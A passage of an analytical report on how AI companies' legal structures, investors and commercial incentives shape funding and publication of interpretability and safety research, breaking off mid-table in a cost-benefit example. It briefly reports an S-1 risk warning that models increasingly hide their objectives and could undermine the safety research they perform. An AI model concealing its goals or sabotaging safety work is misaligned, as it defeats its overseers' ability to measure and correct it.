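SB 21 affects research budgets most by limiting shareholders' demands for company records. Shareholders often use these demands to look for evidence before they sue. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) also describes the limits, which now generally restrict shareholders to formal documents such as board minutes and presentations. If directors had privately given up on any return from their interpretability research, the proof would more likely be in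 their emails than in these documents.

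## How the AI companies' legal structures treat profit and mission

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, an ordinary company. A PBC's board has more freedom than Alphabet's to pay for interpretability research that will never earn a return. But the law doesn't require the board to fund such research, and the people it would protect can't sue if the board doesn't. Funding therefore depends heavily on who picks the directors and how much outside money the company needs.

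### What a public benefit corporation changes

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires such a corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its managers must run it "in a manner that balances" that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Section 365 places the same duty on the directors. The statute doesn't rank or weight the three interests, so it doesn't put the mission first.

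The directors of a public benefit corporation could record that they expected a $200 million interpretability budget to bring shareholders no benefit. An ordinary company's lawyer would not let its directors write that. The public benefit corporation's directors could defend the spending as part of balancing shareholders' interests with the company's public mission, provided they had given those interests some weight.

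Section 365 also protects directors in much the same way as the business judgment rule. An informed and disinterested director meets the duty to balance unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A judge would probably accept a board's decision to spend $200 million on interpretability, as well as a decision to spend nothing on it and put the money into biological safeguards or a faster product.

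Section 367 limits who may sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026 greatly lowered its threshold. Shortly beforehand, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. At the middle of that range, the company's roughly 17 billion shares are worth about $1.25 trillion. A 2% stake would be worth about $25 billion, while a $2 million stake would be about 27,000 shares. A wealthy person who thinks Anthropic neglects either safety or profit can now afford to sue, but would still have to overcome the protection in section 365.

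The intended beneficiaries have no such right. Under section 365, directors owe no "duty to any person" because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated beneficiary is humanity, so almost none of its beneficiaries can enforce the promise. Someone injured by a model might still sue under other laws, but couldn't use the PBC statute to demand better research beforehand.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. A board could promise, for example, that its researchers would find a certain share of the flaws a red team planted in a model, or it could choose a standard unrelated to interpretability. In *Anthropic promises to pursue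 humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, who worries that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble may not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Ortutay also notes that the few PBCs already publicly traded, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than the AI companies.

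### Anthropic's purpose and its trust

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a Form S-1, the document a company gives US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the company's public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Willison (2026) compared charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware and found that the wording had changed once, from a 2021 version in which the company promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." It would be hard to prove in court that the company had failed to meet either version.

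Neither version mentions interpretability. Anthropic's website says the company works to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems," but its legal purpose doesn't include that description. The S-1's opening account of the company's governance refers to AI safety and responsibility in general terms and doesn't single out interpretability.

The company added a body of its own design, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to the standard PBC form. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic wanted a structure that could commit it to safety while still earning profits for investors. The trust's power comes from a special share, one of five classes:

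| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
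| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The trust will have less control over Anthropic's board than the company suggests when it tells investors, accurately, that the Class T directors will make up a majority. As Ortutay explains, the board will have seven seats. The trust fills three directly, and the shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority of votes, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, who may cast the deciding vote, but no one can appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the founders and the trust disagreed over safety, neither could choose the seventh director alone.

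Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that the trustees also can't make everyday decisions. If managers moved all the interpretability researchers to product work, the trustees couldn't order them back. They could only try to replace directors, and they might not be able to replace a majority of the board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The trust would gain control once enough founders had left. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the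 same proportions as the public's.

The trustees' share gives them no financial stake, so they have less reason than the founders to favor profit. Four of the five seats are filled. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organization. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would probably recognize a reckless decision, but they may struggle to tell whether the company has too few people working on circuits.

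The founders' incentives are mixed. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $18 billion at the middle of the November range. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave about $3.5 billion. Their controlling vote doesn't depend on how many shares they own, so they can give the money away without losing control. As at Meta and Alphabet, public shareholders can't vote the founders out, and Anthropic warns them that they generally can't affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote."

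### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic tells investors that it has to balance their financial interests against its mission, and doing so has already cost them. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. Its program to match employees' donations also added $2.0 billion to its costs in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Any such reluctance evidently didn't last, because Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

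Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety, and much of the danger, to sound like a normal company. Its S-1 did include some unusual warnings. The most relevant, reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), is that models are getting better at hiding their objectives and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result." Anthropic also warns that its models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. These risks are commercial reasons to want better interpretability tools, but disclosing them doesn't commit the company to spend anything on reducing them.

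The commitments to buy computing power are far more definite. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure from the October filing. A week later Anthropic gave a fuller total of about $895.4 billion, which includes purchase commitments as well as leases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the results that accompanied it:

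| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.3 billion | Loss of $693 million |
| Second quarter alone | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

The third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing that Anthropic had rented at short notice, along with the donation program. The net loss for the first half was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that it was mostly an accounting loss, because the company had to revalue notes that would convert into shares as its value rose. He puts cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion.

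AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's note based on news reports, adds that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within a year of September 30. That slightly exceeds Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue ($67.8 billion), though its revenue has been growing quickly. About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm, because it depends on conditions or Anthropic can end the arrangement.

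A $200 million interpretability budget would equal about one day of those payments. Anthropic could plainly afford it, and cutting it would barely help pay for the computing. The commitments are more likely to affect interpretability by making some researchers' work more urgent to the business than others', or by making interpretability researchers' share of the company's computers more valuable to product teams.

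### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 that capped investors' returns. In late 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the revised plan, which took effect in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

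The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can remove them. This formal power is much stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, which can choose only three of seven directors without the founders' cooperation. But when OpenAI's restructuring closed, the foundation's and the company's boards had nearly the same members. The foundation also has a large financial stake in the company and receives more shares if the company's value rises enough. Its directors can sincerely want higher profits because these would fund more charity, whereas the trustees of Anthropic's trust have no comparable reason to want a higher share price.

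The attorneys general had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI's assets had belonged to a charity, and state officials enforce charities' purposes on the public's behalf. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions. When the PBC's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, whereas Delaware law ordinarily requires them to balance a company's mission with shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. OpenAI must notify the officials of major changes to its governance.

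If these conditions work as written, OpenAI has a stricter rule for safety decisions than Anthropic does, and outside officials who can insist on it. It is much less clear that the rule covers research budgets. Releasing a model with a known dangerous fault is obviously a safety decision, but hiring ten more people to study sparse circuits looks more like an ordinary management decision, even though it might determine whether anyone finds the fault.

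Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before trial, and OpenAI completed it seven months later with the case still open. Because the ruling concerned an emergency request, it didn't settle whether a donor can hold a charity to its founding purpose once the charity controls a valuable business.

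### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

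Google DeepMind's researchers have no trust or nonprofit to appeal to, only Alphabet's founder-controlled board. A research leader there who wants to keep an interpretability team has to persuade managers, as a leader at Anthropic or OpenAI usually would. The difference in legal structure would matter only if the dispute reached the top of the company. Alphabet has one practical advantage, since it can pay for research out of the profits of an established business and has less need to please new investors.

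### Whether suppliers and investors can overrule a board

Skeptics of these arrangements think legal form matters little because a frontier lab can't survive without enormous amounts of computing power. The investors and cloud companies that supply it want a return, so they will avoid a lab that seems likely to sacrifice profit for safety. Without their support, the lab falls behind and its researchers leave for a better-equipped rival, so its safety-minded charter ends up governing a company with little influence on the field.

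OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best evidence that a board may be unable to use its legal authority without risking the company. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had full legal authority to do. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, had offered them jobs. The board brought Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

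Anthropic depends on suppliers too. Google's Class N shares give it almost no votes, but Anthropic has committed to buy about $121.3 billion of Google's cloud services. Google also competes with Anthropic through Gemini. However, Google can't withdraw from a signed contract just because it dislikes one of Anthropic's decisions, and it would lose a very large customer if it drove Anthropic away. Anthropic also has plenty of cash after the share sale. The bills put more pressure on Anthropic than Google does, because Anthropic must pay them however cautious it wants to be about releasing a model.

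Competition increases that pressure. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo found that the November filing adds a warning that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

Critics say the pressure is already affecting Anthropic. In the exchange that led Amodei to list safety measures that had cost the company money, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin gave his own list of examples, which Mowshowitz reproduces. It includes huge computing deals, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of the safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't show that risks were acceptable. Amodei called the deals and the research spending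 ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other items better. The safety policy was much easier for Anthropic to change than the trust's voting rights would be.

The skeptics' argument is stronger for decisions that cost billions, such as holding back a finished model, than for interpretability research, which costs much less and often improves the product. A cloud company has no reason to threaten a customer over one day's worth of computing payments, so if a lab neglects interpretability, its suppliers probably didn't force it to.

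Control of the board also matters when interests openly conflict. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's sale to Musk in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. A PBC's directors could have weighed the harm to the public and might have refused. Unlike Revlon's board, they could also turn down the highest bidder because that bidder planned to close the company's interpretability team.

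In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets OpenAI's nonprofit controlled, and the board rejected the offer. The directors had other reasons to dislike it, since Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a competing AI company, so the refusal doesn't prove they were putting the mission first. But the decision was up to a nonprofit's board, and a high price alone didn't force it to accept.

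Both sides can therefore cite OpenAI. Its directors could refuse a buyer when employees and investors accepted that decision, but they couldn't keep out a chief executive whom nearly all the staff wanted back. A board's legal powers are most useful when the people the company depends on are divided or indifferent. Those people are usually indifferent to research budgets, so a trust or foundation that cared about interpretability research could probably protect it at little risk.

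### No minimum budget for interpretability

None of these structures sets a minimum budget for interpretability. Delaware's statute requires directors to balance interests but lets them decide how much to spend. The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI govern safety decisions and releases, while the powers Anthropic describes for its trust concern who sits on the board. Alphabet's board can fund as much or as little interpretability research as it likes. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and protecting society against risks from AI, but that money isn't a budget for OpenAI's own interpretability team.

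A public benefit corporation's charter could name research that explains AI models as a specific public benefit, guarantee it at least half a percent of the company's annual spending on computing, and require an outsider to check and publish the figures. Half a percent of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes over the year would be about $350 million. Shareholders with $2 million of stock could then cite the spending minimum in court, which is much easier to argue about than the long-term benefit of humanity. Managers might still meet the target by counting every misuse probe in a product as interpretability, so the charter would also have to define which research counts.

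## Does company funding change which problems are studied?

Companies' published safety research leans more toward work that improves products than universities' research does. No law or charter stops managers from choosing research this way. But interpretability fits the pattern less well than other safety work, and counts of published papers can't show whether money caused the difference between companies and universities.

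### Eighty papers from three companies

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80 and put each into a single category. These were the five largest, with the effect on products that the study expects:

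| Approach | Papers | Share | Expected effect on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful, often quickly |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect and hard to predict |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | Lets customers use models for riskier jobs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | May suggest ways to make models more capable |
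| Power-seeking (tied with honesty) | 3 | 4% | May limit what models can do |

The top and bottom of the table fit a commercial explanation. Human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more pleasant to use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor the versions that already worked over speculative ones such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. Companies would have less commercial reason to study power-seeking, because a model that manages a supply chain needs the same tendencies that worry safety researchers, such as planning ahead and pursuing its goals persistently.

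The three companies published nothing on multi-agent safety, which concerns the dangers that arise when AI systems interact. The study predicted that companies would not gain much more incentive to work on it, or on two other neglected approaches: designing systems to be safe from the start, and deliberately building misaligned models to study.

Interpretability came second even though its commercial benefits were distant. A manager choosing on commercial grounds alone would probably have put more people on robustness.

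Interpretability most likely ranks high because of Anthropic. The study credits the company with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but its full count is 19. The smaller total may be left over from the first version, which missed some papers because of faulty code. Depending on who wrote the other two, Anthropic produced between 63% and 74% of the 19, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI together produced five to seven in 31 months. Without Anthropic's papers, interpretability would have fallen from second place to fourth, so much of the industry's apparent interest in the topic reflects one company's interests.

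Paper counts are also a crude measure of effort, since one paper may take two people a month and another may take twenty people a year. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability papers are fairly safe to publish, while a paper on robustness might teach attackers how to get around a defense. So interpretability's share of the companies' actual research could be well below 24%.

The count is now more than two years old, and it predates the misuse probes that companies have since put into products. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers a longer period, up to 2025, and includes 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. But a language model sorted them by title alone into safety, capabilities and other. Because these categories don't separate interpretability from other safety work, the older study remains more useful on this question.

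### Five companies and six universities

A study of companies alone can't show how their choices differ from anyone else's. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors, which produces smaller totals:

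| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations of those papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 438 | 255 |
| Papers on high-risk uses and effects | 217 | 67 |

About one in six company papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with about one in eight university papers. Companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

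That gap is small, and universities barely studied these subjects either. The differences between subjects are more informative. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and 53 on medicine, while companies published eight and nine. The counts were much closer for accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, with 28 papers from universities and 24 from companies. Customers notice when a model invents a fact or writes broken code, whereas the harm from misinformation mostly falls on other people. The economic argument about external benefits would predict this pattern, though the numbers are small and come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts.

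Lack of data may also hold universities back. A company can see how millions of people use its chatbot, but publishing evidence of harm could invite lawsuits. University researchers would have more freedom to publish such evidence but usually can't get it. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to give approved researchers access to records of how deployed systems behave.

Some critics attribute companies' research priorities to both commercial incentives and the belief that the main danger lies in a future model's own goals. They argue that this combination leads researchers to study models in isolation and neglect what products are doing to people now. They cite Anthropic, which promoted its interpretability work while also documenting that criminals were using Claude for fraud and malware. Anthropic has since used probes to detect misuse in its products, which partly answers the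 complaint.

Delaney and colleagues would like more work on some of the dangers that Strauss and colleagues consider speculative. Both groups found that some research is neglected, but a company that moved staff from interpretability to misinformation would please one group and might disappoint the other. Neither group can say how much interpretability research there should be without first deciding which harms matter most.

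The second study used an OpenAI model to assign each paper to only one of eight categories, so a paper that used interpretability to test a model might count only as testing. The data also appear to omit OpenAI's best-known paper on human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to more than 30,000, so a few famous papers can dominate the citation totals. Still, when the researchers accounted for topic, company papers had roughly 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%.

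### The wider influence of industry

Companies can also influence what university researchers study. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (*The growing influence of industry in AI research*, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. It also hired about 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Ahmed and his colleagues worried that public-interest research would suffer because universities couldn't afford the computing power, data and staff to offer an alternative.

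These figures measure industry's presence, not its effect on topics. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found that papers involving private companies covered a less diverse range of subjects than university papers and had more influence. Company researchers specialized in deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, health and the ethics of AI. This suggests one reason companies would study how to explain large networks and leave Rudin's scorecards to other people. It doesn't suggest that a focus on deep learning discourages interpretability research as a whole, since most of the field exists to explain deep learning.

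The more recent *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined funding instead of employment, using about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. But the citation gap may exist because companies are good at finding promising researchers, whose work would have been cited anyway.

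Researchers have studied this question for longer in medicine than in AI. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly about health. In the 19 that compared topics by sponsor, industry tended to favor research on products it could sell. Seven others used internal company documents, which showed firms promoting topics that supported their legal and political positions. AI research has very little evidence from internal documents. Most of the tobacco and drug company documents became public through lawsuits, and no comparable collection exists for AI companies' research plans.

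### When a company gives researchers freedom

The economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein developed a model that helps explain why an employer might leave researchers alone for years and then start directing them. In *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008), an idea passes through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which moves the idea forward with probability *p*, or an alternative, which never does. She prefers the practical approach with probability α. If an employer makes her take the approach she likes less, it is as bad for her as losing *z* in pay.

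A university lets her choose, so it can hire her for an ordinary wage *R*. A company makes the choice for her and has to pay more to make up for the lost freedom. If reaching the next stage is worth *V*, their expected gains are:

- University: α*pV* − *R*
- Company: *pV* − *R* − (1 − α)*z*

Control increases the company's gain by (1 − α)(*pV* − *z*), so it is worth paying for only when *pV*, the expected value of progress, is greater than *z*, the scientist's dislike of being told what to do.

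For example, let *z* be $200,000 and *p* be 5%. If the next stage is worth $2 million, practical work has an expected value of $100,000, so it is better to leave the scientist free. If the next stage is worth $20 million, the expected value is $1 million, so it is better to direct her. An idea usually becomes more valuable as it gets closer to the market, so the model predicts freedom early on and control later. The economists also warn that a company may take over an idea too soon, because it will do so as soon as it expects a profit, even if the idea would develop better at a university.

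There is some evidence that scientists accept this trade. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let them publish offered about a quarter less money.

The history of interpretability fits the model in one respect. The early work had little commercial value, and researchers largely chose their own problems. Misuse probes are worth a great deal to companies, so managers now have more reason to decide who builds them. This shift could happen without anyone caring less about safety.

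In another respect the model fits badly, because the researchers who had this early freedom worked for companies. They also didn't obviously give up pay for it, since AI companies pay far more than universities. One explanation is that Anthropic's founders wanted the same research as the people they hired. Another is that universities can't offer complete freedom in this field, since a professor may choose any topic but can't study Claude's activations without Anthropic's help. Someone who wants to study them may get more money and more freedom by joining the company, at least until managers want different research. Delaney and colleagues nevertheless think universities are well suited to interpretability, since researchers can improve many techniques on smaller models and publish the results.

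### Three explanations of the same pattern

If company researchers publish more on commercially useful topics than university researchers do, the company may have redirected them, perhaps by refusing computing power for other projects. It may instead have hired people who already preferred those topics. Or its researchers may work on the same topics as university researchers, while the company publishes only some of the results.

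These explanations call for different remedies. If companies redirect their staff, a protected budget or more freedom inside the company would help. If a company hired only people who already wanted to build monitors, those measures would do little, and outside funding for other researchers would do more. If the problem is selective publication, the neglected research already exists, and the remedy is to get it released.

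*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked AI researchers' careers and found that those who worked on deep learning or had more influential papers were more likely to leave universities for industry. Some of the difference between company and university topics must therefore have existed before companies hired them. Citations of the researchers' work rose after the move, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed, which is consistent with companies publishing less of the researchers' work or shifting them toward products.

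Economists test whether funding itself affects research by studying funding changes that researchers didn't choose. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examined American university researchers whose fields lost a large amount of federal money, part of which was replaced by private funding. The researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies, while more of their work ended up in patents owned by private firms. The study covers many fields and doesn't concern AI companies' own staff, but it is better evidence of cause than a comparison of who publishes what. It suggests that the source of funding affects at least who gets to use the results.

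Nobody has published a similar study of interpretability. One could compare interpretability researchers' topics before and after they moved from universities to companies, using similar researchers who stayed behind as a control. If their topics changed soon after the move, the companies would be more likely to have redirected their work, although some researchers might have moved because they already wanted to change topics. If their topics stayed the same, the companies' hiring choices would explain more. Published papers would still leave out any work the companies had kept to themselves.

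### Research that stays inside the company

Selective publication can distort these comparisons. A company might complete 50 interpretability projects and 50 robustness projects in a year, but publish 40 of the interpretability projects and only 10 of the robustness projects because robustness results could help attackers. An outsider counting the papers would conclude that the company devotes 80% of this work to interpretability, when the true figure is 50%.

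In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They based the story on interviews with current and former researchers. The company could now hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One former researcher said the company had become reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. A person close to the company replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes kept researchers from spending time on papers that would never be approved.

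A company's rules about which papers can be published can change what people study, even if no manager forbids a topic. A researcher who knows that the company will probably block a paper has a reason to choose another topic.

The effect on the volume of research is less clear. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that competition and the company's move from pure research toward building Gemini may explain it. But they also found notable declines at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have no secret product to protect, so part of the fall may be because the database was slow to add recent papers.

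Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics," and that a manager had told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone." The researchers removed their references to Google's products. The paper's topic didn't change, so a study that sorts papers by topic would miss this kind of influence.

Other companies have become more guarded. OpenAI left the model's size, design and training data out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The Information reported in 2025 that Meta had added another review for papers from FAIR, its long-standing research lab. That December, Wired reported that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded the work.

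A company may also withhold research for the public's sake. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up the field. This policy also protects its trade secrets, so it is hard to know how much the stated reason matters. Whatever the reason, safety makes up a larger share of the company's publications than of its research.

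None of these accounts describes a company blocking an interpretability paper. Interpretability is probably among the safest subjects for a company to publish on, since it seldom makes a product look bad. That could change as the work becomes more useful. A company might publish a map of a small model's circuits but hesitate to explain exactly how the probe it uses to detect misuse works, because attackers and competitors would read the paper.

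### How Anthropic divides its computing power

Figures on computing power avoid some of these problems because they include research that a company never publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report three things, including how they divide their computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the proposal followed Amodei's call for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic argued that computing power is one of the easiest parts of AI research for outsiders to verify.

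Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of the computing power it spent on AI research and development from July 13 to July 20. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes it as safety's share of the computing used for research by AI systems themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as those systems' share of all the company's research computing. The 6% is the better figure to rely on because the 12% would not measure safety research if EconoTimes is right.

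Anthropic's 6% estimate probably understates the share of its research effort that goes into safety. IT之家 notes that the company described the estimate as conservative. It left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing that runs its safety classifiers. Safety research also usually needs less computing than training a new model. A highly paid researcher who spends a month studying one circuit may use very little computing.

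The figures don't isolate interpretability or show how much of it falls within the 6%. Training a large sparse autoencoder to look for deception would presumably count as safety research. Using interpretability to find out why a model writes faulty code might count as both safety and capabilities research, which the estimate excludes. Running a misuse probe in a product probably belongs with classifiers, which the estimate also excludes. The most profitable uses of interpretability may therefore be the least likely to be counted.

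Even a severe cut to interpretability computing could be hard to detect from the safety share. If interpretability used 1% of Anthropic's research computing and the company reduced that to 0.2%, the safety share would fall from 6% to 5.2%, assuming the freed computing went to non-safety research. Because the sample covers only about a week, one large safety experiment could easily hide that drop. The figure also can't show a trend until Anthropic reports it again using the same method.

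Research can also receive more computing power while its share of the total falls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips, a common type of AI processor, in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. Research and training used about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, and serving customers used the rest. Research still gained, because half of 1.7 million is more than twice the entire 2024 capacity.

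All of these numbers depend on companies describing themselves accurately. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data so they can monitor such measurements. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that every frontier company regularly report how it uses its computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the computing power they can see is used as the company says, and that the company isn't hiding any more. The proposal is mainly meant to make a slowdown in AI development enforceable, but the same audits could show whether safety research gets less computing power when product teams need more chips.

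Lifland's example categories are capabilities research, safety research and serving customers, so interpretability would be counted within safety research and not shown separately. An auditor who already had access to the records could separate it with little extra work, and could also distinguish probes for current products from research not aimed at any product. Computing records would still miss work that mostly takes people's time, so the company would also need to report how many researchers work on each type of research.

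## Do firms abandon costly research?

A company that considers only profit will stop some research that would be worth finishing for everyone else. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a new interpretability method and needs another $50 million to finish it. The method has a 30% chance of working, in which case it would earn the company $120 million. Continuing would bring in $36 million on average (0.3 × $120 million) and cost $50 million, an expected loss of $14 million, so the company stops. The $100 million already spent is a sunk cost, which doesn't affect the decision because the company can't recover it either way.

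Now suppose a working method would also be worth $100 million to people outside the company. The expected benefit to society is $66 million (0.3 × $220 million), so finishing the project would gain society $16 million. Other chances of success give different answers:

| Chance of success | Company's expected gain from continuing | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$26 million | −$6 million |
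| 30% | −$14 million | $16 million |
| 45% | $4 million | $49 million |

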